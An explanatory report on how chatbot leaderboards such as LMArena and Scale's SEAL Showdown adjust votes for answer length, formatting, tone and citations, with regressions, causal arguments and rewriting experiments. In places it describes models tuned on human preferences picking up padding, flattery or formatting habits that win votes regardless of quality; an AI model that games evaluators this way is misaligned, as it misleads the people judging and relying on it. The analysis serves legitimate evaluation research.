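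The tone coefficients are much smaller than the length coefficient, and only the differences between them are meaningful. Every answer has exactly one of five tones, so the five tone differences in any battle add up to zero, and each column can be calculated from the other four. This violates the rank condition for the style coefficients, although the software can still return a solution. The negative coefficient for neutral answers therefore shows only that a neutral tone does worse than a positive one, not that it loses votes in itself.

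If LMArena left the tone columns unscaled, the gap between neutral and very positive is 0.0285 + 0.0258 = 0.054, or about 9 points. If it divided them by their standard deviations, as in the 2024 method, the gap is larger. It would be about 19 points if both standard deviations were 0.5, an invented but plausible figure. Tone matters less than length, but 19 points is more than the combined effect of one scaled unit of headers, lists and bold text.

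LMArena also published how often each tone beat each of the others. Each figure below is the win rate of the row's tone against the column's.

| | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | – | 65% | 54% | 40% | 43% |
| Negative | 35% | – | 36% | 29% | 22% |
| Neutral | 46% | 64% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Positive | 60% | 71% | 59% | – | 45% |
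| Very positive | 57% | 78% | 64% | 55% | – |

Surprisingly, very negative answers beat both negative and neutral ones. In the current version of its post, Arena suggests that many of these battles come from prompts such as "Roast me", where the visitor wants an insulting answer. This seems likely, and it means that the right tone depends on the prompt, which a single coefficient for each tone can't take into account.

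Arena also concludes from the table that voters prefer emotional expression to dry facts. The win rates are weak evidence for this because they don't adjust for which models write in which tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, which corresponds to about 98 points. The regression gives only 9 to 19 points, or about 15 to 31 on the same assumptions if length and formatting are left out. Most of the raw advantage must have another source, probably that the stronger models of early 2025 also tended to write more cheerful answers.

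The classifier may also confuse tone with content. LMArena's example of a very negative answer is a reply to a user who asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The chatbot says, bluntly but correctly, that this never happened and that the question is nonsense. In the example of a negative answer, the chatbot criticizes the wording of a riddle about Sally's sisters and then gives the wrong solution, seven instead of one. If curt answers are also wrong more often, the regression will attribute to tone some of the votes they lost because of errors. LMArena acknowledged that positivity might correlate with quality in ways it hadn't measured, and its post reports no check of the classifier against human readers.

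LMArena highlighted three models whose positions changed when it controlled for style and sentiment together. Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose. These changes are relative to the plain ranking, so they include the effects of length and markdown. Judging by the coefficients, tone seems to have added fairly little. If Maverick had been very positive in every battle and its opponents neutral, the tone correction would have lowered its score by 9 to 19 points, compared with a gap of roughly 100 points between the two versions of Maverick.

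The rest of that gap must come from length and formatting, from better answers, or from kinds of style that neither set of features measures. A compliment to the visitor, a joke and an offer of further help might all count as "very positive", although voters may respond to them differently. Meta could also tune its model on far more than ten features, because a model trained on human preferences can learn any habit that wins votes, even one nobody has named.

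### When style control became the default

LMArena meant to add sentiment control to every category of the leaderboard, but Arena's changelog, which starts on 14 July 2025, has no entry for it. The original style control moved from an option to the standard view. LLM Reference, an outside site that tracks benchmark results, labels the style-controlled text ranking of 28 October 2026 as the "default view". andreferretti also compared the style-controlled dataset with what the website showed when reporting that the dataset was out of date.

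No primary source gives the date when style control became the text leaderboard's default. LMArena named style control as one of the site's features in its relaunch announcement of 27 May 2025 but didn't mention a new default, and the changelog has no entry on the default.

LMArena most likely made style control the default on the text leaderboard between 22 April and 26 August 2025, and probably before the changelog began in July. In its sentiment post of 22 April, LMArena still used "overall" for the ranking without style control. On 26 August, Arena announced that the search leaderboard would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and contrasted search with ordinary chat, which makes sense only if style control was already the default for other leaderboards.

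Arena doesn't seem to have published a reason for making style control the default. One obvious possible reason is the aim Li and colleagues had in 2024, to keep the effects of style out of a model's estimated strength. The Maverick affair would have made this more urgent. The default matters because most people quote whichever rank they see first. If style control had been the default in April 2025, the experimental Maverick would have appeared in fifth place rather than second.

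### Why the search leaderboard is different

The search leaderboard ranks models that search the web before answering. It opened on the new site on 6 August 2025, and less than three weeks later Arena switched its default to the ranking without style control. Arena explained that the effects of style "are different for search than they are for ordinary chat" and that the team wanted to study them first.

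The most detailed evidence comes from *Search Arena*, a study by several members of the same team. It covers 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models, collected between March and May 2025. The study follows the 2024 method of adding normalized feature differences to the Bradley-Terry regression.

| Feature | Coefficient | Arena points per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all prompts | 0.334 | 58 |
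| Length, factual lookups only | 0.156 | 27 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 36 |

The overall coefficient for length was larger than in ordinary chat, where it was about 0.24 to 0.25. With 12,652 votes, the standard error should be roughly 0.02, so the difference is probably not due to chance if both studies scaled length the same way. The coefficient was less than half as large for factual lookups, where answers averaged 168 words, compared with 393 for requests for analysis and 423 for creative writing.

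Style control can accommodate a different length coefficient for search, because a regression fitted to search votes can estimate its own. Citations are a bigger problem, because voters preferred answers with more of them and the four original features don't include them. Answers that draw on more sources often have more to report, so a regression without a citation feature may attribute some of the citations' appeal to length.

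Adding such a column would raise the question of whether citations count as style. People want links to good sources from a search engine, so removing the effect of citations could penalize a model for providing them, but a link that doesn't support the claim beside it is only style. To see whether voters could distinguish supporting links from unsupporting ones, the researchers used a language model to check each cited page in about 800 conversations against the claim it was attached to.

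Voters rewarded irrelevant citations about as much as citations that supported the claim, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Few visitors seem to open the links, although the researchers stress that all their results are correlations, and an answer with many irrelevant citations may also be better in other ways. Still, a count of citations would not separate those that support a claim from those that don't, because doing so requires reading the cited pages.

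Voters also seemed to care where the citations came from. Among answers with the same number of citations, those that linked to technical sites (coefficient 0.073), community blogs (0.061) and social networks (0.057) tended to get more votes, and those that linked to Wikipedia tended to get fewer (−0.071). After looking at losing answers that cited Wikipedia, the researchers suggested that its articles are often too broad for the question or too old for a request about current events. If so, the Wikipedia coefficient would reflect how relevant the answer was, and controlling for Wikipedia links would remove a real difference between answers.

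In a side experiment on the ordinary text leaderboard, the team treated citations more like style. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, hiding the search version's inline citations so that they would not sway the votes. The two versions came out about even over 544 battles, with 143 wins for the version with search, 156 for the version without it and 245 ties. On text-processing tasks, such as rewriting a passage, the version without search did slightly better, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.077). The researchers noticed that this version often used headings and lists on those tasks, so layout may have affected the result even with citations hidden.

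As of 26 October 2026, the changelog has no entry reversing the decision on search, so the ordinary model is presumably still the default there.

### SEAL Showdown and loading time

In September 2025 Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, launched a competing leaderboard that used style control from the start. *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes the method. People use Scale's chat application for their own purposes and choose a model to talk to. The application occasionally offers them a comparison between that model and another one. They can decline before they see any answers, and the models' names stay hidden until they have chosen an answer.

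Scale uses the same regression as Arena, with three style features: the differences between the two answers in token count, number of markdown elements, and loading time. Scale describes these features as plain differences rather than ratios like those of LMSYS.

All three features were associated with more votes, but Scale AI published only the direction of the effects, not the coefficients. Its unadjusted win rates give an idea of the size of the length effect. The left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the two sides are interchangeable, about 13% of these comparisons were ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the longer answer won about 73% of the time, equivalent to a lead of roughly 175 points. Some of that lead must be due to strong models that also write a lot.

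The preference for slow answers is surprising. Scale suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. Its regression can't test this, and Scale accepts that something it didn't measure may be responsible. For example, a model might take longer on a prompt because it is working out a better answer.

The table shows how the ranks of selected models changed with each control.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
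|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from length control. When Scale controlled only for loading time, Claude Opus 4.1 in "thinking" mode, which reasons at length before answering, fell from 2nd to 7th, while the ordinary version fell to 4th. With all three controls, the thinking version scored 26 points lower than the ordinary one. Scale found that thinking helped on difficult prompts, but most of its users' prompts were easy. If the extra time produces better answers, controlling for loading time also removes some of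 the credit for them.

Controlling for markdown alone raised OpenAI's o3 from 9th to 5th, because o3 often returned text without markdown through the interface that Scale used, and Scale chose not to ask for any. The adjustment seems justified here, since the missing formatting was partly due to settings that a developer could change with a short instruction. Adding the controls for length and loading time lowered o3 back to 9th.

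SEAL Showdown provides evidence that people other than Arena's visitors also prefer long, formatted answers. Most of its users are occasional participants, and about 60% made three comparisons or fewer. They aren't typical of the public, however, since 89% have been to college and their median age is 31. The evidence is also harder to check than Arena's because Scale doesn't share the votes behind its rankings, so outsiders can't refit the regression. Withholding the votes makes it harder for developers to tune their models to the leaderboard, but it requires readers to trust a company that does business with the industry whose models it ranks.

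### Correcting for screen position and shared developers

Scale's regression includes two extra terms even without the style features. One is a constant, which accounts for any general preference for the left or right side of the screen. The other marks the model the user was already talking to, in case people favor it. Arena adopted a similar adjustment in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles.

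Arena found two biases in these votes. Visitors favored the answer on the left (Model A), and they favored models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a column for each bias to the regression for the text, vision, search and document leaderboards. This keeps both effects out of the model scores, as style control does for length. So even the search leaderboard, which doesn't apply style control by default, now uses a regression with added features.

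The preference for the left-hand answer has little effect on the rankings if each model appears equally often on both sides, because it helps and hurts every model about the same. The advantage for shared developers doesn't cancel out. If it raised the chance of winning between equal models from 50% to 53%, it would be worth about 21 points. If a popular developer's models then had this advantage in 30% of their battles and their opponents never did, those models would score about 6 points too high without the correction, because many people were already using that developer's models. Arena hasn't published either coefficient, so the real figure could be larger or smaller.

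Screen position doesn't affect an answer's quality, so Arena loses nothing by adjusting for it. The case for adjusting for the other bias is less clear. A model from the same developer as the first may write in a similar tone and format, which visitors who chose the first model presumably like, but it may also be better at continuing a closely related model's work.

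## What the adjustment removes: style, quality, or both

Correcting for a shared developer may remove an advantage that a model deserves. Correcting for length may do the same, and this matters more because the length coefficient is so large. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, but nobody asked the voters why. Depending on the reason, style control removes either a bias or part of what made the answer good.

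### Three reasons why longer answers might win

Voters may like length for its own sake. A long answer looks like more work, and people who can't check the facts may take its bulk as a sign of care. The model determines the length, and the length sways the vote:

model → length → vote

If voters prefer longer answers only because they are longer, a developer could win votes by padding every answer with empty sentences. In that case, style control works as intended, because it subtracts the votes won by length and leaves the rest.

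Better content may also take more words. Suppose someone asks why their bread doesn't rise. One model blames old yeast. Its opponent also mentions overheated water and too much salt, and explains how to test the yeast. The extra causes make this answer longer, and they are also why it wins:

model → content → vote

content → length

In this example, length has no causal effect on the vote, so padding an answer would not help. Content confounds the relationship between length and votes because it influences both. The regression does not include content, so it attributes the win to length, and style control removes points that the model earned by giving more information about bread.

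Formatting, finally, may help the reader. In the kettle example from the first section, the numbered list had the same steps as the plain answer but was easier to follow:

model → layout → ease of use → vote

In this case, layout leads people to vote for an answer because it makes the answer easier to use. Style control therefore removes part of the answer's quality even if it estimates the effect of layout perfectly. An experiment that added lists to half of the answers couldn't show whether voters found the lists useful or just liked tidy pages, since votes would rise either way. It would also have to measure something like how quickly people found the step they needed.

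There is some evidence that formatting helps. *What Wins a Vote?*, the analysis of Compar:IA, cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, bold type and similar signals improved what people remembered and could apply. Those people were learning from teaching materials, though, and not choosing between two answers. In the French votes themselves, one standard deviation more code blocks went with 13% higher odds of winning on coding requests and 6% lower odds on writing tasks. A general taste for decorated answers wouldn't produce opposite signs. (The researchers sorted the prompts by keyword and haven't validated the sorting, so the exact figures are shaky.)

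In the French data, a standard deviation of extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among short answers but only 6% among long ones. This fits the idea that longer answers win because they contain more useful content, since a very short answer is more likely to lack something the visitor needed. But visitors who simply prefer longer answers could also care less about extra length once both answers fill the screen. *What Wins a Vote?* concludes that its data can't determine how much of the length effect is bias and how much is quality.

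### Style as a consequence of the model

LMSYS calls style a confounder in its 2024 post, but admits that the definition is "to some extent up to our interpretation". By the usual definition, a confounder of a model's effect on votes would have to influence which model answers. Length can't do that, because the site picks the two models before either responds. The model determines the style, so style is a mediator, one way the choice of model affects the vote. Dubois and colleagues call length an "undesirable" mediator in their work on AlpacaEval.

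Controlling for a mediator changes what a score measures. If a drug lowers blood pressure partly by helping patients lose weight, comparing treated and untreated patients of equal weight leaves out the benefit that comes through weight loss. The remaining benefit is called the controlled direct effect, and it can be much smaller than the total effect that matters to a patient.

In the worked example from the second section, model A led model B by 70 points in the plain ranking and by 27 under style control. The 70 points are A's total advantage with these voters, and anyone who replaces B with A gets all of it, because A's longer answers come with the model. The 27 points are the advantage A would have if both models wrote equally long answers, which they usually don't. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* puts the question as "What would the preference be if everyone has the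 same style?" Dubois and colleagues list among their method's limitations the simplifying assumption that this is the comparison one wants.

The question is also vague, because A's answers could be shortened in many ways. A developer could cut the pleasantries, drop the examples or leave out half the steps, and voters would react differently to each. The regression uses whatever differences in length happen to occur between prompts, so its estimate of the effect of length mixes the effects of all these changes.

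Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang of the Arena team discussed style control in Latent Space's *In the Arena*, a podcast interview recorded about two months after the post. They said the goal was to estimate the causal effect of a model's identity with length held equal, and that the regression does this under certain conditions, "not always verifiable ones". An important condition, which the bread example violates, is that nothing unmeasured influences both the style of an answer and the vote.

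### When unmeasured quality rises with length

Let L be the scaled length difference between the two answers in a battle. Let Q be the difference in some quality that nobody has measured, such as the number of useful facts. Suppose that voters respond to both:

log-odds = strength difference + τL + κQ

Here τ is the effect of taste, or what one unit of length is worth when the content is the same, and κ is what one unit of quality is worth. Suppose also that when the same two models meet on many prompts, each extra unit of length tends to come with δ extra units of quality. Apart from a constant for each pair, which goes into the strengths, Q is then δL plus a remainder unrelated to length. Substituting this gives

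log-odds = strength difference + (τ + κδ)L + remainder

The regression includes L but not Q, so its length coefficient is close to τ + κδ instead of τ. (This is approximate in a logistic regression because the remainder also shrinks the coefficients a little.) Leaving out length had inflated LMSYS's list coefficient in the same way. The team could fix that by adding length, but it has no quality variable to add. More votes would only make the estimate of τ + κδ more precise.

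In an invented example, suppose voters' taste for length contributes 0.10 per unit of length. Each unit of length also brings 0.30 units of quality, and each unit of quality contributes 0.50, so content contributes 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. The regression's length coefficient is the sum, 0.25. Model A, whose answers are one unit longer than its opponent's, loses 43 points under style control, but only 17 of those points came from voters' taste for length, and the other 26 came from content.

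The same coefficient could come from other mixtures. The next table applies four of them to A's plain lead of 70 points.

| Effect of taste | Effect of content | A's lead under style control | A's lead with only taste removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 27 | 53 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 27 | 70 |
| 0.35 | −0.10 | 27 | 10 |

All four rows predict essentially the same votes, so we can't tell from the published coefficient of 0.249 which one is closest to the truth. In the last row, longer answers tend to be worse, perhaps because models ramble when they don't know the answer. Voters' preference for length is then stronger than the coefficient, so style control removes too little.

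The 26 points count as earned only if A's usual extra length is as informative as the extra length in its occasional long answers. But A might begin every answer by repeating the question, and still write more when it has more information to give. The coefficient would still be 0.25, because it comes almost entirely from variation between prompts, but the repetition would have gained A only 17 points. Style control would still subtract 43, so A's controlled score would again be 26 points too low, this time because the correction subtracted points for content that the padding never supplied.

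In some battles, a wordy model and a terse one write equally long answers. If both models write longer answers when they have more substance to include, the wordy model's answers in these battles have less substance than usual and the terse model's have more. Comparing the models at equal length therefore favors the terse one.

### Style that stays in the score

Style control can also remove too little. If a model wins votes through a style feature that isn't measured, such as the cheerful tone that sentiment control was meant to catch, those votes still raise its estimated strength and appear to reflect substance.

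Both errors can affect the same model. Suppose that A, besides writing longer and more informative answers, has a cheerful tone that adds 0.05 in log-odds, or 9 points. The content makes its controlled score 26 points too low and the tone makes it 9 points too high, so the score is 17 points too low overall. A terse, cheerful model's score would be too high for both reasons.

Adjusting for more features removes more of the remaining style effect but may also remove more quality. *What Wins a Vote?* includes vocabulary variety, measured as the share of distinct words in each 50-word stretch of an answer. Answers with one standard deviation more variety had 17% higher odds of winning, about twice the increase for length. Varied vocabulary may be a matter of style, but using precise technical terms also raises this measure.

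Some models' ranks depend heavily on which features are controlled for. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places after an adjustment for formatting alone, and 48 after one that also covered length, vocabulary, readability and sentence structure. The fuller adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. Some of that movement may come from correcting better for style, and some from removing credit for good writing.

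### What comparing answers to the same prompt fixes

Hard questions need longer answers than easy ones, but this alone doesn't distort the length coefficient, because both models in a battle answer the same prompt. A request for a legal analysis lengthens both answers and gives neither side an advantage. *What Wins a Vote?* makes the same point, that topic alone can't predict which side wins.

The model strengths also address the worry that good models generally write more, because the strengths absorb any constant gap in quality between models. In the French data, before the researchers accounted for model strength, an increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 29% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in sentence length with 24%. Afterwards, the figures were 11% and 2%.

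That leaves the differences between two particular answers. Both models got the same bread question, and one still found more causes. A shared prompt also doesn't help when a model's quality and length vary together from one prompt to the next.

Refusals are a clear case because they are short and usually lose. Suppose a model refuses 5% of its prompts in about 30 tokens, while its opponents write 400. With the standard deviation of 0.3 from the earlier illustration, each refusal is nearly three units shorter than the answer it faces. If the model wins a tenth of those battles and half of the others, the refusals lower its rating by about 14 points. They also lower its average length difference by about 0.14 units, so style control with a coefficient of 0.25 restores about 6 points. Some of the points that Claude models gained in 2024 could have come from this effect, but LMSYS didn't publish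 the refusal rates needed to check.

Dubois and colleagues measured how much a developer could gain on AlpacaEval by cutting off bad answers. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The resulting answers won only 3.7% of comparisons, but length control raised this to 25.9% without the penalty on large coefficients and to 12.2% with it. Chatbot Arena is less exposed to this manipulation because all models share one length coefficient, which a single developer can barely change.

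### The Arena team's own caveat

In the post introducing style control, LMSYS called its analysis "still observational" and warned that length may be correlated with substantive quality, which the analysis does not measure. It gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

Suppose a user asks two models for the original price of a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. One replies "$48", having added 20% to the sale price. The other explains that $40 is 80% of the original price, divides 40 by 0.8 and gets $50. Working through the steps made the second answer both longer and correct, so a voter who prefers it for being correct also adds to the evidence that voters like length.

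This example has become less convincing since 2024 because many models now reason in a separate text before they answer. If the voter sees only the final answer, these models can solve the shirt problem in a single line. But an explanation can still be useful to the reader, and a thorough answer takes more words than an incomplete one.

To address these limits, LMSYS planned to add causal inference methods to its pipeline and run randomized trials on the effects of length, markdown and other features. Such a trial would add length or formatting to answers at random, so style would no longer depend on how much content an answer had. When the team spoke to Latent Space, it still described causal inference as something it hoped to learn more about. Arena's April 2025 post on sentiment control repeated the warning about unobserved confounders but didn't mention a randomized trial.

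### Which score should count

Supporters of the controlled score want a leaderboard to measure what a model can do. LMSYS wrote that the adjusted strengths should better reflect a model's "intrinsic ability", and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* uses similar language. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) says that rankings should reflect "underlying capabilities rather than superficial aspects of presentation". Dubois and colleagues give the practical reason that people think of a benchmark as a test of the model, so its result shouldn't change much when someone tells the model to be brief or detailed.

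They also argue that a feature such as length can lose its value as a sign of quality once developers optimize for it. AlpacaEval originally left length uncorrected because human raters showed similar biases. After it became a public leaderboard, its creators found that developers could exploit those biases in ways that human raters would probably not have rewarded.

Style control discourages padding, but in the hypothetical example it also affects the reward for useful detail. The table shows what happens to a model's score when its developer changes the answers and the style coefficients stay the same.

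| Change to the answers | Plain score | Controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| Add one unit of pure padding | +17 | −26 |
| Add one unit of length with the usual amount of content | +43 | 0 |
| Remove one unit of pure padding | −17 | +26 |

Under style control, adding detail of ordinary usefulness does not raise a model's score, even though voters prefer the more detailed answers. The added detail has to be more useful than usual for its length. One can defend this as a reward for concise writing, but it is different from ignoring length. The first row matches the pattern in Arena-Hard-Auto for three models that the team told to give more detail.

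In RSI Arena, the median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens in the first stage to 508 in the second, yet its controlled score relative to NVIDIA's own version of the model rose from −207 to −35. Its earlier answers may have been too short to be useful, in which case the gain reflects a real improvement. A linear correction may also be too weak when answers grow from a few sentences to a full page. The model also had three more days of training, so the scores alone can't separate these explanations.

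The argument for the unadjusted score is that the Arena set out to measure people's preferences. In 2025, LMArena described its leaderboard as showing "which AI models people genuinely prefer", and listed tone and formatting among the components of preference. On this view, the score needs no correction for a clear layout or a friendly manner. A company choosing a chatbot for people like the Arena's visitors would miss part of what its users like if it ignored these qualities.

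This argument is stronger for human votes than for LLM judges. An LLM judge is meant to approximate human preferences, so it is wrong if it favors length more than people do. Dubois and colleagues could therefore test their correction against Chatbot Arena's votes, which they called a "silver standard". There is no similar reference for testing the Arena's own votes, so anyone who says that its voters overvalue length must appeal to a different standard, such as accuracy or what the voters would choose after checking the facts.

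Angelopoulos and Chiang leaned toward this view in 2024, at least for the default ranking. They told Latent Space that it wasn't clear whether human biases were good or bad, and that the team tried not to judge them. They also suggested adjusting scores for a model's cost or size, to see which models do unusually well for theirs. A price-adjusted score wouldn't measure a model's true quality, and they presented style control similarly, as an extra analysis for people who want it.

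One of the hosts had expected style control to become the default. The guests said they were still considering this, but that by making it the default "you're introducing your opinion". One of the speakers objected that "no opinion is an opinion". The objection is fair, because leaving style control off by default is also a choice, and it lets developers gain rank by padding their answers.

The team later reversed that choice. According to *RSI Arena*, style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025, which fits the period given in the previous section. LMArena was thus removing part of people's preferences from its main ranking in the same year that it promised to show what they genuinely prefer. The adjustment is compatible with that promise if "genuinely" excludes liking length for its own sake, but the regression can't separate that from a preference for more complete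 answers.

Surge AI, which sells human-labeled data and so has a stake in the matter, rejects both scores. It argues that Arena voters don't check facts, and calls correcting their votes afterwards "alchemy". Surge is right that style control can't reveal a false claim that no voter noticed. But if it means that the votes are worthless, it goes too far, because crowd votes agreed well with those of experts in the Arena's early tests.

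If style control mainly removed bias, we might expect the controlled ranking to agree better with tests that don't depend on votes. *What Wins a Vote?* tested this on seven benchmarks. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into one score. Across 38 models, its rank correlation was 0.717 with the plain ranking, 0.703 with the ranking controlled for formatting, and 0.635 with a fuller adjustment that included length and vocabulary. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, though every difference was within the margin of error. These tests also measure little of how well a model explains things or writes a letter, so they aren't a complete standard either.

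Individual results can make the controlled ranking look better than this. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th, which would look right to anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the stronger model. But it also moved Gemini 3.1 Pro from 15th to 27th, still behind the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although 3.1 Pro scores about 15 points higher on the Epoch index. Judging the method by whether its results look right would measure how well it matches opinions people already held.

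*What Wins a Vote?* recommends publishing both rankings and describing style control as a choice, because it may remove part of an answer's completeness along with its style. One of the three researchers works for Compar:IA, which applies style control by default. *RSI Arena* reports both scores. In the first stage, NVIDIA's own version of the model led the best agent-trained version by 1,182 points to 1,161 without style control. With style control, the two were nearly level, at 1,095 and 1,094. In the regression, length and formatting account for voters' preference for NVIDIA's answers, but this does not show whether the longer answers were also more useful.

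## Experiments that vary style and content separately

Researchers can estimate only the sum τ + κδ from ordinary votes, where τ is voters' taste for length and κδ is the value of the content that tends to come with it. Experiments can estimate the two parts separately. Votes between two answers with the same content but different lengths depend on τ, while votes between answers that match in length and layout, one of which contains a mistake, depend on κ. Researchers have tried both, often with small samples and more often with language models as judges than with people. A less direct approach is to check whether style control brings a ranking closer to results on tests that have right answers.

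### Answers with planted flaws

Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji collected deliberately flawed answers for *Style over substance* (2025). Some contained factual errors, some were too short and some had grammatical mistakes. Crowd workers, experts and language models compared the answers. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than those that were too short or ungrammatical.

The low ratings for short answers are weak evidence of a stylistic preference, because shortening an answer usually removes useful detail. Ratings of answers with bad grammar are better evidence, because bad grammar can leave the facts intact. Someone who prefers a fluent answer with a factual error to a correct but ungrammatical one has either missed the error or doesn't mind it much.

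Wu and Aji also tried collecting separate ratings for different qualities, including accuracy. This improved the language models' judgments of accuracy but didn't significantly improve the crowd workers'. The crowd workers had probably missed many of the errors, since they would presumably have given lower accuracy ratings to answers with errors they noticed. Arena's visitors may well miss many errors too.

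### Rewriting an answer to change its style

To vary style alone, researchers usually ask a language model to lengthen an answer or turn it into a list without changing anything else. Language models don't follow this instruction perfectly. For example, a model may also fix typos when it lengthens an answer, so judges could prefer the new version for its spelling rather than its length.

*RATE* (2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. For example, a language model makes the original answer longer, then makes the longer version short again. The method compares these two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both rewrites contain the language model's corrections and turns of phrase. The method was designed for reward models, which are trained to score answers the way people would. Using two rewrites instead of one considerably changed the estimated effect of length on their scores.

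Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, applied the method to prompts from Chatbot Arena. They chose 100 one-sentence English questions, had GPT-4o write the answers, and made pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting or jargon. They also tested flattery and vagueness, using other questions. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority vote decided the preferred answer. Four reward models and three LLM judges compared answers altered in the same ways.

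The models preferred the list version 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. On lists, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs. If the 89.5% applies to the reward models, the majority must have chosen the list in at least about 75% of pairs. That is good evidence that people like lists, or at least believe they are easier to use.

The result for length is less clear. LLM judges differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they generally favored the altered versions more than people did. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. Because the human correlation for lists was positive, people must on balance have slightly disliked the other four changes, which is hard to reconcile with a strong human preference for wordiness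 itself.

Bharadwaj and colleagues relied on the second rewrite to keep the content the same. It cancels accidental changes that both versions share, but not information that the language model adds while lengthening. In their sample pair on the benefits of exercise, the short version names three benefits. The long one also mentions jogging, cycling and cortisol, and recommends at least 30 minutes a day. Some readers would want those details, so they might vote for the long version because of its content rather than its length. Their sample list has the same three benefits as the sentence it replaces, so lists test the effect of style more cleanly than length does.

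The experiment also used only 100 pairs, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. It could easily fail to detect an effect the size of Arena's length coefficient, which corresponds to a win rate of 56%. Unlike Arena visitors, the participants were told to pay close attention to content and formatting, and had to justify each choice in writing.

Raters also differ from one dataset to another. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures how strongly the votes in a dataset favor particular traits. Verbosity scored 0.16 in votes from Arena, 0.26 in the PRISM dataset and 0.34 in the MultiPref dataset. An experiment with different raters could therefore overstate how much Arena's voters like long answers.

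A 75% win rate for lists is equivalent to about 190 Arena points, while one scaled unit of lists was worth only 5 points in the 2024 regression. Turning prose into a list may amount to several units, but that would explain only part of the gap. The two figures are still compatible, because layout was nearly the only difference between the answers in the experiment. In an ordinary battle, the answers also differ in their facts, tone and completeness, so layout affects the outcome only when the choice is close. Rewriting experiments can therefore show that a preference exists, but they don't give a value of τ that Arena could subtract in place of its own coefficient.

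### Correct answers of different lengths

Another way to control content is to use questions with known answers, as *One Bias After Another* (2026) does for reward models. Each comparison pairs an incorrect answer with a correct one that is either verbose or concise. A reward model without a length bias should pick the correct answer equally often in both cases. This method ensures only that both versions answer the same question correctly, so the verbose one may still explain more.

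Every reward model in the study had a significant length bias, but the direction varied. An older model scored verbose correct answers above incorrect ones, although it did no better than chance when the answers had their original lengths. Some newer models had been trained on data selected to remove the bias toward verbosity, which could lead them to score concise wrong answers above correct ones. Style control could overcorrect in the same way, as it seems to have done for Llama's heavily formatted answers in the Arena-Hard-Auto test with system prompts.

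The results for reward models may not apply to people, however. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favored lists, links, bold text and emojis. They could also give a reward model a strong format bias with biased examples that made up less than 1% of its training data, so a small difference in data can give two reward models different format biases.

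### Agreement with tests that have right answers

If the style-controlled ranking agreed more closely than the original ranking with tests that have an answer key, that would support the adjustment. It wouldn't prove that the adjustment had removed only the effect of superficial preferences, because these tests don't measure clarity.

Suppose voters care equally about accuracy and clarity, and the two are unrelated across models. A model's score is then the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, so its correlation with a perfect test of accuracy is 1/√2, or about 0.71. An adjustment that removed clarity completely would raise the correlation to 1 by discarding half of what voters cared about. A fall in correlation is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the most capable models write the longest answers.

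No one seems to have published this comparison for Arena's own two rankings. The closest comparison is in *What Wins a Vote?*, which uses French votes from Compar:IA. Its unadjusted ranking agreed slightly better with the Epoch Capabilities Index than either adjusted ranking did, as the previous section noted. The table below gives the Spearman correlation between each ranking and each of six narrower tests.

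| Test | Models | No control | Formatting only | Formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed questions) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
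| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The only improvement is on Aider Polyglot under the fullest adjustment, and with ten models that could easily be due to chance. The other rows agree in direction, but many of the same models appear in several rows, which makes that agreement weaker evidence. On GPQA Diamond, the 95% interval for the effect of formatting control runs from −0.063 to +0.035, so a small improvement is still possible.

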